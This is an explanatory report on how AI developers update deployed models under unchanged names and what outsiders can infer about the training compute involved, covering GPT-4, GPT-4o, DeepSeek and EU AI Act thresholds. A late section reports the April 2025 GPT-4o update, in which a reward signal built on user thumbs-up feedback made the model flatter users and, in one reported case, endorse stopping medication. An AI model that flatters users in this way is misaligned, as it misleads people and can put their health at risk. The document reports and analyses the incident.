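# Same-name updates to deployed AI models and what outsiders can learn about their training compute

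## Model names, training stages and how compute is counted

Companies that offer large AI models through chat apps and paid interfaces keep changing them after release. Some changes come with a new name, as when GPT-4o followed GPT-4. A same-name update changes the weights of a deployed model but keeps its public name, though a date at the end of the name may change. The weights are the numbers inside the model, billions of them in a large one, that training adjusts and that determine the model's output for a given input.

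People outside the companies care about these updates partly because of training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to make a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Further training adds to the total, and some legal duties begin when the total passes a set number. The developer knows how much compute an update added, but outsiders usually see only a new date or a paragraph about improved style and have to guess the amount.

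### What a customer gets under a name

Software sends requests to a model through an application programming interface (API), and each request names either a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, usually identified by a date, that customers can request by its exact identifier. An alias is a name such as "latest" that the developer can point at a different snapshot at any time. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page lists three snapshots, from 13 May, 6 August and 20 November 2024, and shows the plain name gpt-4o as an alias for the August one, which is neither the original nor the newest.

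Naming conventions differ between companies and change over time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to put a date in every model identifier and also offer shorter aliases. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, those aliases moved to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release. Anthropic dropped the dates starting with the 4.6 generation. Its *Model IDs and versioning* warns that many people think the new dateless names also move to newer snapshots, when each one refers to a single snapshot whose weights and configuration never change. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same form, is a snapshot.

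OpenAI also keeps some names whose underlying model it changes on purpose. OpenAI's *Changelog* records four updates to the alias chat-latest between late June and late November 2026, each to match the model then running in ChatGPT. For an older alias of this kind, chatgpt-4o-latest, OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o* page lists no dated snapshot, so customers could not stay on one version or go back later to compare two. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded a remark by Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, that OpenAI always gives a changed model a new API name, with chatgpt-4o-latest as the explicit exception.

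Chat app users mostly don't choose a snapshot. Unlike API customers, they also get a system prompt, a block of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the company periodically revises this text for its apps, and the revisions don't apply to the API. The same weights can therefore behave differently in the app and the API. For current models, Anthropic publishes only one of the versions of the core prompt, which covers some chats with web search switched off.

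### Four changes behind an unchanged name

Developers train a model in stages. Pretraining is the large first training run, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. It produces the base model, which has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant. Post-training is all the training after that, mainly supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, the answers are scored, and training adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. A developer can post-train the same base model many times, and each round produces a different assistant.

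The most limited update a company can make under an unchanged model name is to the system prompt or the serving setup (the systems that pass requests to the model and handle its output), which involves no training. Anthropic lists the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic among the parts that may change while the weights stay the same, and acknowledges that such changes occasionally produce small differences in behaviour. The differences can be larger. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed an image encoding bug that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna understood pictures, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Both models kept their names. The fix appears to have changed only the code around the weights, but OpenAI's notice does not rule out a change to the weights themselves.

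Redoing post-training from the same base model changes the weights. The Chinese developer DeepSeek was unusually explicit about doing this when it upgraded the model behind its V4-Flash interface to a version labelled 0731. It said that the new version had the same structure and size as the earlier preview and that it had only redone the post-training.

In continued pretraining, the developer trains an existing base model on new data with the pretraining objective, then post-trains the result. DeepSeek did this for V3.1 to extend the length of text the model could handle. Its release note lists 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training on top of V3. The model's page divides these into 630 billion in a first phase, ten times as many as the same phase had used for V3, and 209 billion in a second. Customers who called the API name deepseek-chat received the new model without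 changing their software.

The largest change is a new pretraining run, which replaces the base model. If the model name is an alias, it can also stay the same through this change. DeepSeek moved deepseek-chat to V3.2 in December 2025 and to V4-Flash in April 2026, three months before the name's planned retirement. V4-Flash belongs to a new generation with its own model sizes, so a new pretraining run is the most likely explanation, though a new generation number doesn't prove it.

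DeepSeek's notes are unusually informative. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* entry for GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026 is more typical, describing replies that are easier to read and better paced, with fewer bullet points. OpenAI may have done only new post-training, which is the natural guess because post-training largely shapes style, or it may have continued the pretraining first. The entry would read the same either way, but the compute used can differ by a factor of a thousand.

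### Counting the operations

There are two standard ways to put a number on a training run. One counts operations from the design of the model and the amount of data:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (for practical purposes, the weights) and D is the number of training tokens, counting a token again each time the model trains on it. The 6 is about how many operations training takes per parameter per token. In the forward pass, the model processes a token and makes a prediction. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the pass takes about 2P FLOP. In the backward pass, the training program works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. *Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, puts this at twice the compute of the forward pass, or 4P,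 which brings the total to 6P per token. For mixture-of-experts models, in which only some parts of the network work on any one token, P should include only the active parameters.

The other way starts from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation, the fraction of that peak the chips achieve. U is well below 1 because chips in a big cluster spend much of their time waiting for memory or for each other.

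The European Commission (2025), the EU's executive body, gives both formulas with worked examples in the annex to its July 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act. One example is an anonymous language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI applies the hardware formula to an image model from 2020 whose developer reported roughly 2,500 chip-days on a chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second. With an assumed utilisation of 0.3, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

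Epoch AI prefers the token formula where it has enough information, because the hardware formula tends to need a guess about utilization (U). Its method notes give 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs, but it used 15 to 35 percent in a separate estimate of what Chinese developers spend on training. Two careful people with the same chip count and dates could therefore get answers that differ by a factor of two or three. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, also considers the token formula more precise in its *Issue Brief*, but it accepts both formulas, as does the Commission. Developers can fill in either formula from their own records, but outsiders often lack most of the inputs, which limits what they can infer from a release.

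### An invented example

This example is hypothetical, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A developer pretrains a base model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP for the whole run. Over the next year, the developer makes three further changes to the model, all under the same name.

| Invented stage | Tokens | Cost per token | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the base run |
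|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the base model | 15 trillion | 6P | 9 × 10^24 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 1 billion | 6P | 6 × 10^20 | 0.007% |
| Continued pretraining | 1 trillion | 6P | 6 × 10^23 | 6.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 500 billion | 2P + 6P | 4 × 10^23 | 4.4% |

Reinforcement learning uses more compute per token because the model has to generate the tokens before it can learn from them. Generating them needs only forward passes, at 2P per token, and training on them takes the usual 6P.

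These amounts of compute are easier to compare as time on a cluster of 10,000 chips running at 40 percent utilisation. Each chip has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the figure the European Commission uses for Nvidia's H100. The base run would take about 26 days and the continued pretraining 42 hours. Reinforcement learning would take 28 hours, and probably more in practice, because it tends to use chips less efficiently. The fine-tuning would take two and a half minutes. Users might well notice the fine-tuning most, if it changed the model's tone, so how different a model feels is a poor guide to how much compute went into the change.

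The reinforcement learning row is the least certain because it assumes that the developer trains once on every token the model generates. If the model generates ten tokens for each one the developer keeps, the compute per kept token rises from 8P to 26P, and the stage comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 14 percent of the base run. Nobody could determine that ratio from the finished model. The ratio also matters more than it used to. According to Epoch AI, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, and methods such as synthetic data generation and reinforcement learning for reasoning have since taken a growing share. The invented model still fits the old pattern, with 96 percent of its total in pretraining and continued pretraining, but many current models probably don't.

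The four rows in the table add up to just over 10^25 FLOP, a legally significant amount. The base run alone falls 10 percent short of 10^25.

### Why anyone wants the figure

Regulators want an easy, early way to tell which models deserve attention. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that people can be expected to use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, which makes any failure more serious, and that regulators have turned to compute to identify such models. The best-known example is the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model has capabilities on a par with the most advanced ones once its cumulative training compute, the sum over its stages, exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Unless the developer persuades the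 Commission that the model poses no systemic risk, it must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The EU's detailed rules cover exactly what belongs in the sum, but the developer of the invented model could cross the threshold during an ordinary year of updates without changing the model's name.

Compute is hard to measure at this scale, even for the developer. The European Commission asks for an estimate accurate to within 30 percent. For the invented base run, that margin is 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than double the compute of all three updates together. An honest company could therefore make all three updates and remain within the margin of error of its first report.

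Some developers' safety policies raise the same issue, because they tie a new round of safety tests to the compute added since the last round. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued for fewer reports on updates. It proposes that when several variants of one pretrained model exceed a threshold, the developer should report only the best of them in a fixed period, such as every six months. It argues that assessing every variant would be expensive and teach little. That is reasonable for the two-and-a-half-minute fine-tune but less convincing for heavy reinforcement learning, and the Forum grants that variants of one base model may have qualitatively different capabilities. Under its proposal, developers would never report a separate compute figure for many same-name updates.

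Whether outsiders can tell how much further training an update took is a separate question from whether the update triggered a new report of compute. DeepSeek voluntarily published the token count for V3.1, while a notification under the AI Act goes to the Commission, and the public may never see the number in it.

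## GPT-4 and GPT-4o: successive versions under two names

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. By the spring of 2025 it had issued about a dozen further versions under those names or close variants. For each version, the table gives what OpenAI announced and the knowledge cut-off, the date after which the model's training data contains little or nothing.

| Date | Version | What OpenAI announced | Knowledge cut-off |
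|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | gpt-4-0314 | Launch of GPT-4 | September 2021 |
| 13 June 2023 | gpt-4-0613 | Function calling | September 2021 |
| 6 November 2023 | gpt-4-1106-preview | GPT-4 Turbo: longer prompts, lower price | April 2023 |
| 25 January 2024 | gpt-4-0125-preview | Fewer unfinished tasks | December 2023 |
| 9 April 2024 | gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | Stable GPT-4 Turbo | December 2023 |
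| 13 May 2024 | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Launch of GPT-4o | October 2023 |
| 6 August 2024 | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Structured Outputs | Not announced |
| 12 August and 3 September 2024 | ChatGPT version | A version users prefer; better use of files and memory | Not announced |
| 20 November 2024 | gpt-4o-2024-11-20 and ChatGPT version | More natural writing | Not announced |
| 29 January 2025 | ChatGPT version | Newer knowledge, better image understanding, maths and science | June 2024 |
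| 27 March 2025 | ChatGPT version | Better coding and instruction following | Not announced |
| 25 April 2025 | ChatGPT version | A more proactive style; withdrawn four days later | Not announced |

### GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes pretraining on public and licensed data, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of answers steer the training. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware, the training compute and how it built the dataset, citing competition and safety.

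The GPT-4 technical report gives compute only as a ratio. To show that it could predict a large model's performance from small ones, OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. L is the model's prediction error, C is compute, and a, b and c are constants set by the fit. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final error. The chart shows each model's compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, which is set to 1. Readers could therefore calculate GPT-4's compute from an absolute figure for any of the small models, but OpenAI gave none. The FLOP figures for GPT-4 are outsiders' estimates.

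In June 2023, OpenAI announced the first update, gpt-4-0613, in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). It had fine-tuned this snapshot to recognise when a request needs an outside tool and to write the call to that tool in a fixed data format. Two weeks later OpenAI moved the alias gpt-4 to the new snapshot, which automatically switched customers who had not asked for gpt-4-0314 by its exact name. On 20 July OpenAI added a note that most of its metrics had improved but that some tasks might have got worse, and that customers could stay on a fixed snapshot for this reason.

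The announcement contains no token count, chip count or training time. Microsoft's *gpt-4* catalogue page lists the same training-data cut-off, September 2021, for both the March and June snapshots. Given the unchanged cut-off and OpenAI's use of the word "fine-tuned", the update was most likely post-training. In the API, the plain name gpt-4 seems to have moved to a new snapshot only this once. It still pointed to the June snapshot in February 2024, according to OpenAI's *Models* page, and in April 2026, according to the retirement notice in OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

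On 6 November 2023 OpenAI previewed newer weights under a longer name, GPT-4 Turbo, which it presented as the next generation of GPT-4. The model accepted more than 300 pages of text in one prompt, and its input tokens were a third of the old price. A price cut that large suggests a smaller or more efficient network, which would normally need its own pretraining run. But OpenAI may also have had business reasons for the cut, and it did not describe the network or the training.

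The January 2024 preview is more revealing because part of the change went unannounced. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) described the update as a fix for "laziness", the model's tendency to leave tasks unfinished, and did not mention newer knowledge. But OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo Preview* page gives a knowledge cut-off of 1 December 2023, about seven months later than the November preview's.

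Only eight weeks separate the cut-off from the release, and pretraining a very large model takes months, so OpenAI probably didn't gather all the data first and then pretrain from scratch. It may have continued training an existing base model, or added the newest data at the end of a run already under way. These two approaches would use vastly different amounts of compute, and OpenAI hasn't published enough to tell which, if either, it used.

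The stable GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024 kept the December cut-off, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo* page and Microsoft's catalogue. In the catalogue's training time field, Microsoft notes that the provider has not supplied the information.

### Did GPT-4 get worse?

By the summer of 2023, many regular users thought GPT-4 had declined since its launch. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), of Stanford and Berkeley, measured how it had changed. They sent identical prompts to the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, using the default system prompt and setting output randomness close to zero. To see how much answers varied by chance, they gave each GPT-3.5 snapshot the same opinion survey twice. Between two runs of the same snapshot, 3 to 7 percent of the answers differed, compared with 27 percent between the March and June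 snapshots.

| Task for GPT-4 | Measure | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, 1,000 numbers | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers", 500 questions | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions, 100 | Answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey, 1,506 questions | Answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Programming problems, 50 | Accepted as written | 52.0% | 10.0% |
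| The same programs, extra text removed | Accepted | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| Questions that combine several sources | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing questions | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

Several of these swings come from the form of the answers. The June version wrapped its programs in formatting marks that the automatic judge could not run. Once the researchers removed the marks, it scored higher than the March version. The March version did worse on questions that combine several sources because it often failed to use the answer format that the surrounding software expected. In at least one case, the software threw away a correct answer. On a test that asked for a yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4's compliance fell from 99.5 percent to 0.5 percent. The June version still used the brackets, but it capitalised the word inside them.

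The prime-number test drew the most attention. In the first draft, GPT-4's accuracy on it fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June. But every number in that draft's test was prime, so a model that always answered "composite" would have scored zero. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) noticed this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version called nearly everything prime and the June version called nearly everything composite. In their interpretation, neither version could test for primes, and the update had only changed the default guess.

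In the revised paper, which added 500 composites, accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent. Its breakdown of the June answers supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The June version called nearly 99 percent of the numbers composite, so it scored 49.9 of a possible 50 percentage points on composites and 1.2 of 50 on primes. It recognised 2.4 percent of the primes, the same figure as in the first draft.

The March result is harder to interpret because the two groups used different composites. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which can be recognised as composite because they end in an even digit or a 5. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. If the March version still recognised 97.6 percent of the primes, its overall 84 percent implies that it got about 70 percent of the composites right, hardly more than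 the last digit alone would give. Chen and colleagues checked eight of the March answers by hand and judged the reasoning mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions, though one answer wrongly stated that 4,323 is not divisible by 3. There is only weak evidence that GPT-4 had, and later lost, a real skill at classifying numbers without an easy factor.

The model's answers clearly became shorter. When asked to think step by step, the March version wrote 638 characters on average and the June version wrote about four, in effect just "No". Working through the steps had raised the March version's accuracy by 24 points. The June version skipped the steps, and the instruction did not change its accuracy.

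Narayanan and Kapoor drew a general distinction from this between capability, which is what a model can do under some prompt, and behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular one. They argued that capabilities come from pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat, while cheap and regular fine-tuning shapes behaviour and can bring out or suppress capabilities. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4 fit this. The base model and the post-trained model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, but post-training greatly improved the model's score on a test of resisting common misconceptions. Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that it is very difficult to say in general whether GPT-4 is getting better or worse, and the data support this.

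Settling this dispute would reveal little about training compute. If the June version really was worse, its lower score doesn't correspond to any particular amount of training, since a small batch of badly chosen examples could teach a model to answer in one word. If only its behaviour changed, the update was probably post-training, which narrows down the type of training but not the amount. In the invented example of the previous section, the fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning both count as post-training, yet their compute differs by a factor of more than 600. Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that developers never repeat pretraining also no longer holds as a general rule, as DeepSeek's V3.1 shows. The behavioural tests can't detect such a case, because a developer could continue pretraining a model and then post-train it to answer in the old style.

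The study was possible only because OpenAI kept the March snapshot available alongside the June one. Willison (2023) thought the lack of release notes might be the bigger story, and asked how anyone could build reliable software on a platform that changed every few months in undocumented ways.

### GPT-4o: dated snapshots and a moving ChatGPT version

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o as a cheaper and faster model that it described as matching GPT-4 Turbo's intelligence. Within three months the name covered both dated snapshots in the API and a changing version in ChatGPT. Schmalbach recorded this split in August 2024 in *OpenAI Forks GPT-4 into Separate ChatGPT and API Models*. At that time, the API name gpt-4o still pointed to the May snapshot, while chatgpt-4o-latest followed the version in ChatGPT. The new August snapshot added Structured Outputs, which makes answers fit a data format that the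 customer defines. OpenAI later moved gpt-4o to the August snapshot and left it there, and ChatGPT users were soon several versions ahead of API customers using that name.

An update may barely change a model's scores on capability tests, as the August snapshot of GPT-4o shows. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (Aug 2024)* page gives it 127 on an index that combines many benchmarks, against 128 for the 13 May snapshot. Both score 49 percent on a set of hard science questions and 84 percent on a broad test of knowledge. A light round of post-training would produce that pattern, but so might a heavy one aimed at something the benchmarks don't measure, such as reliable formatting. OpenAI told API customers to expect changes in behaviour when they moved from the May snapshot to the August one, and it classed such changes as backwards-compatible.

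The public record for the ChatGPT line is the release notes that OpenAI has kept since July 2024. OpenAI was unusually candid in the entry for 12 August 2024, writing that users tended to prefer the new version, that it was not a new frontier-class model, and that the company did not yet know how to describe such differences in detail. It also said its team was constantly adding good data, removing bad data and trying new research methods, which is consistent with any amount of training. The September entry mentions uploaded files and memory, and the November entry adds more natural writing. The entry for a GPT-4o mini update on 5 November is a single sentence stating that the update had happened.

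The notes cover every later ChatGPT version of GPT-4o, but no entry gives a token count, a chip count or a training time. They are also not a complete list of updates to other models. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of its reasoning model o4-mini after its monitoring tools detected more content flags. OpenAI had deployed the snapshot less than a week earlier to improve the length of the model's answers. The notes have no entry for that deployment, and the public learned of the update when OpenAI removed it.

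### What a later cut-off shows

The entry for 29 January 2025 is the most informative in the GPT-4o series because in it OpenAI disclosed that it had extended the training data cut-off from November 2023 to June 2024. OpenAI also reported gains in image understanding, maths, science and general knowledge. The updated model used more emoji and was still called GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

A cut-off that moves seven months forward shows that OpenAI trained the model on newer material. Together with the broad gains, the later cut-off makes continued pretraining more likely than for the 2024 updates, whose notes mostly concern style and file handling. It is better evidence than benchmark scores or users' impressions, because adjusting a model's tone doesn't teach it several months of events.

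A new cut-off still leaves the amount of training compute unknown. In the previous section's invented example, the original pretraining run took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and continued pretraining took 6 × 10^23. Training the same model on just 10 billion tokens of recent news and web pages would take 6 × 10^21. A developer could truthfully report the same new cut-off after training of any of these three sizes, although the largest uses 1,500 times the compute of the smallest.

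The cut-off date is also imprecise. OpenAI said that the vast majority of the original GPT-4's pretraining data ended in September 2021, and added in a footnote that both the pretraining and post-training data contained a small amount of more recent material. A model can therefore contain information about some later events without having been updated. Sources also disagree by a month about GPT-4o. TechTarget gives October 2023 as the cut-off at launch, while OpenAI's January 2025 entry gives November 2023 as the cut-off before that update. The difference may reflect an unannounced change between launch and January 2025, or just loose dating, and it is too small to base an estimate on.

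Asking a model for its training cut-off doesn't help much. Microsoft told customers that GPT-4 Turbo had certainly been trained on data up to April 2023 but would generally answer "September 2021" when asked, as older versions did. It suggested stating the right date in the system prompt, which changes the answer without any training. A BGR reporter asked the models in ChatGPT the same question in May 2024 for *GPT-4o Is The Best ChatGPT Model, But It Has One Weakness*. GPT-4o answered May 2023, months before its documented cut-off. The model listed as GPT-4 answered December 2023, which is a GPT-4 Turbo cut-off, so the app was probably running Turbo under the older name.

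A training-data cut-off can sometimes show that one model was not continued from another. GPT-4o came out after GPT-4 Turbo but has an earlier cut-off, October 2023 rather than December 2023. If both dates are right, GPT-4o can't be a continuation of the December Turbo model, because it would have inherited that model's newer data. Its base model either came from a separate run or branched off from an earlier stage. A later cut-off wouldn't show whether a model was continued or trained from scratch, because either kind could have one.

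Outsiders can no longer examine the January 2025 version. The weights with the June 2024 cut-off reached API customers only through chatgpt-4o-latest, which switched to newer weights at the next update. In March 2025 OpenAI said it planned to bring that month's improvements to a dated API model in the coming weeks, but the general-purpose GPT-4o snapshots on its list end with November 2024.

### Release notes and retirement in 2026

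OpenAI still runs both arrangements. When it last updated the alias chat-latest, in November 2026, it advised customers to use the GPT-6.2 models for production work and the alias to try the newest chat improvements. OpenAI now identifies changes that involve no training more clearly in its release notes. In January 2026 it labelled one change to GPT-5.2 Instant as a revision of its system prompt. In February it explained that it had reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem, partly by accident, and had restored one of the settings. It still describes changes that may involve training only in qualitative terms. In March 2026, for example, it said that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teaser-style phrases.

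OpenAI retired GPT-4o in stages. It first removed the model from ChatGPT around the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back after some paying users asked for more time and said they preferred its warmth. OpenAI (2026) announced the final date in January, when only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but business and education customers kept it in their custom assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

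The API versions have lasted longer. OpenAI shut down chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February 2026 and the original gpt-4-0314 on 26 March. It scheduled gpt-4-0613, the stable GPT-4 Turbo and the first GPT-4o snapshot to shut down on 23 October, and none of the three is still on its list of upcoming retirements. The two snapshots that Chen and colleagues compared are therefore gone from the standard API, and anyone who wants to revisit the argument about them has only their saved responses. The last general-purpose GPT-4o snapshots, from August and November 2024, will shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI announced this three months ahead, on 14 October 2026, on a page that promises at least six months' notice for generally available models.

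## The April 2025 GPT-4o update and its rollback

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o lasted only a few days in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI has published more about how it made this version than about any other update to the model, because it had to explain a public failure.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. In its release note, OpenAI listed better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and maths, and subtle changes to make the model more proactive. The update went to ChatGPT but not to the API, and OpenAI published no new benchmark scores with it, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025).

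Users objected right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it had potential. The exchange appears in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Other replies were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) includes a reported case in which the model endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication.

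By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the version. Late that night it edited the system prompt as a quick fix but did not say what it had changed. Willison suspected that it had removed an instruction to "match the user's vibe". Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Part of the flattery may therefore have come from the prompt rather than the new weights.

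OpenAI started the full rollback on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours to complete it, to keep the service stable. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that free users were back on the earlier version and paying users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). During the rollback, two people using "GPT-4o" could get answers from different weights.

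OpenAI has not named the version it restored, and outside accounts disagree. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies it as the snapshot of 20 November 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as the late March version, known inside OpenAI as GG (the withdrawn version was HH). The March version is much more likely, because OpenAI called the restored version the previous one, and going back to November would also have undone the later knowledge cut-off GPT-4o received in January. But GG had problems too. Altman had complained that recent updates, not just one, had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

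### How OpenAI made the update

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. It wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, but gave little detail about the training. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and is the main source on how the company updates ChatGPT.

OpenAI wrote that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, each with new post-training. Its release notes list six ChatGPT versions for the same period, including the withdrawn one, so OpenAI either left out that version or considered one of the others minor. OpenAI post-trains a model by fine-tuning a base model on ideal answers written by people or existing models, then running reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which are scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users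 like the answer.

OpenAI often tests many small adjustments to this process separately, then combines the successful ones in a single candidate. The April adjustments included better use of user feedback, changes related to memory, and "fresher data". Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination may have made the model sycophantic.

The adjustment OpenAI explained most fully was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal carries 10 percent of the total weight, the honest answer scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63. If it carries more than one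 third, the flattering answer scores higher and training pushes the model towards flattery. At 40 percent, for example, the flattering answer scores 0.72 and the honest one 0.68.

The two training runs in this example would use the same compute, apart from the compute needed to produce the new signal. A developer could therefore change one number in the training recipe and alter a model's character for the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

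"Fresher data" is the only phrase in the explanation that suggests anything besides post-training. It could mean recent conversations and example answers, which OpenAI could add during fine-tuning, or newer text for continued pretraining. The first seems more likely, because OpenAI announced a new knowledge cut-off in January but not in April.

### The checks before launch

OpenAI described several checks on a candidate model. Automated tests cover maths, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff then talk to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Safety tests can block a launch, but at the time they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users and with high-stakes topics such as suicide. OpenAI used tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. Finally, a small share of users try the candidate in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those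 of users on the current version.

The April candidate did well in automated tests, and A/B testers liked it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that testers were also more likely to return to it daily. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

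Models that might be among the most capable get further checks for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI publishes its safety testing in system cards for what it calls "big new launches". It did not explain why smaller launches go without one, but it had expected the April update to be fairly subtle, which would have left little new to document. The weakness of this approach is that OpenAI has to judge how big a launch is before it knows how the model will behave with hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI later wrote that there is no such thing as a small launch.

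Even a system card might not have revealed how much compute the update used. OpenAI's *gpt oss* card, which covers two models whose weights anyone can download, gives the amount of pretraining data only as "trillions of tokens", which could mean two trillion or twenty trillion. None of the checks in the May account depends on how much compute an update used.

### Where each update started

OpenAI's account of the April update gives no token count, number of chips, training time or FLOP figure, so outsiders have none of the inputs for either standard compute formula. It also omits how many candidates OpenAI trained and how much weight the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal carried.

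The release dates put at best a loose limit on the April update's training compute. Four weeks passed between the March and April releases, so if April's training continued from the finished March version, it had to fit into roughly that time. But the cluster assumed in the invented example earlier, 10,000 H100 chips at 40 percent utilisation, can do about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP in four weeks, which is more than the whole base run in that example. If April's training started from the base model instead, it could have begun well before the March release, and the four-week limit would not apply.

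The starting point also changes the cumulative sum. Call the compute of the base run B, the post-training of the launch version S₀, and the post-training of each later update S₁, S₂ and so on. If each update starts from the previous version, the weights after update n contain the results of all the earlier rounds:

C = B + S₀ + S₁ + … + Sₙ

If the developer returns to the base model each time, the earlier rounds drop out:

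C = B + Sₙ

Suppose the invented base run used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the launch version and five updates each needed a round of reinforcement learning at 4 × 10^23 FLOP. If each update starts from the previous version, the model's cumulative training compute passes the EU's 10^25 threshold at the second update and reaches 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP by the fifth. If each update starts again from the base model, the total for each version is 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which stays below the threshold however many updates follow. The developer does the same amount of training in both cases, and its release notes could be identical.

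OpenAI's description of post-training begins with a base model, which suggests that each update starts again from one, but the description is general and may apply only to the first version of a model. The base model may also have changed, since the January update probably involved continued pretraining. Even after a fresh start, some of the compute used to train an older version of GPT-4o could indirectly influence the new weights if the older version wrote some of the new one's example answers, as OpenAI's description allows. In *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project gives its best guess at which OpenAI models come from which. It thinks that most are modifications of one another and describes the pattern as a secret dependency graph.

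### Counting withdrawn and discarded training

A rollback withdraws an update from users, but the developer has still used the compute that trained it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, HH was only one of many versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI's engineers made for the April update, each with a slightly different recipe. OpenAI chose a handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety, tested those on users, and released one. After the rollback, none of the candidates was in general use.

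The invented model can show how much the two totals differ. Suppose the base run and one round of post-training for its served version used 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer then trains ten candidates from that version at 4 × 10^23 FLOP each, releases one, and withdraws it four days later.

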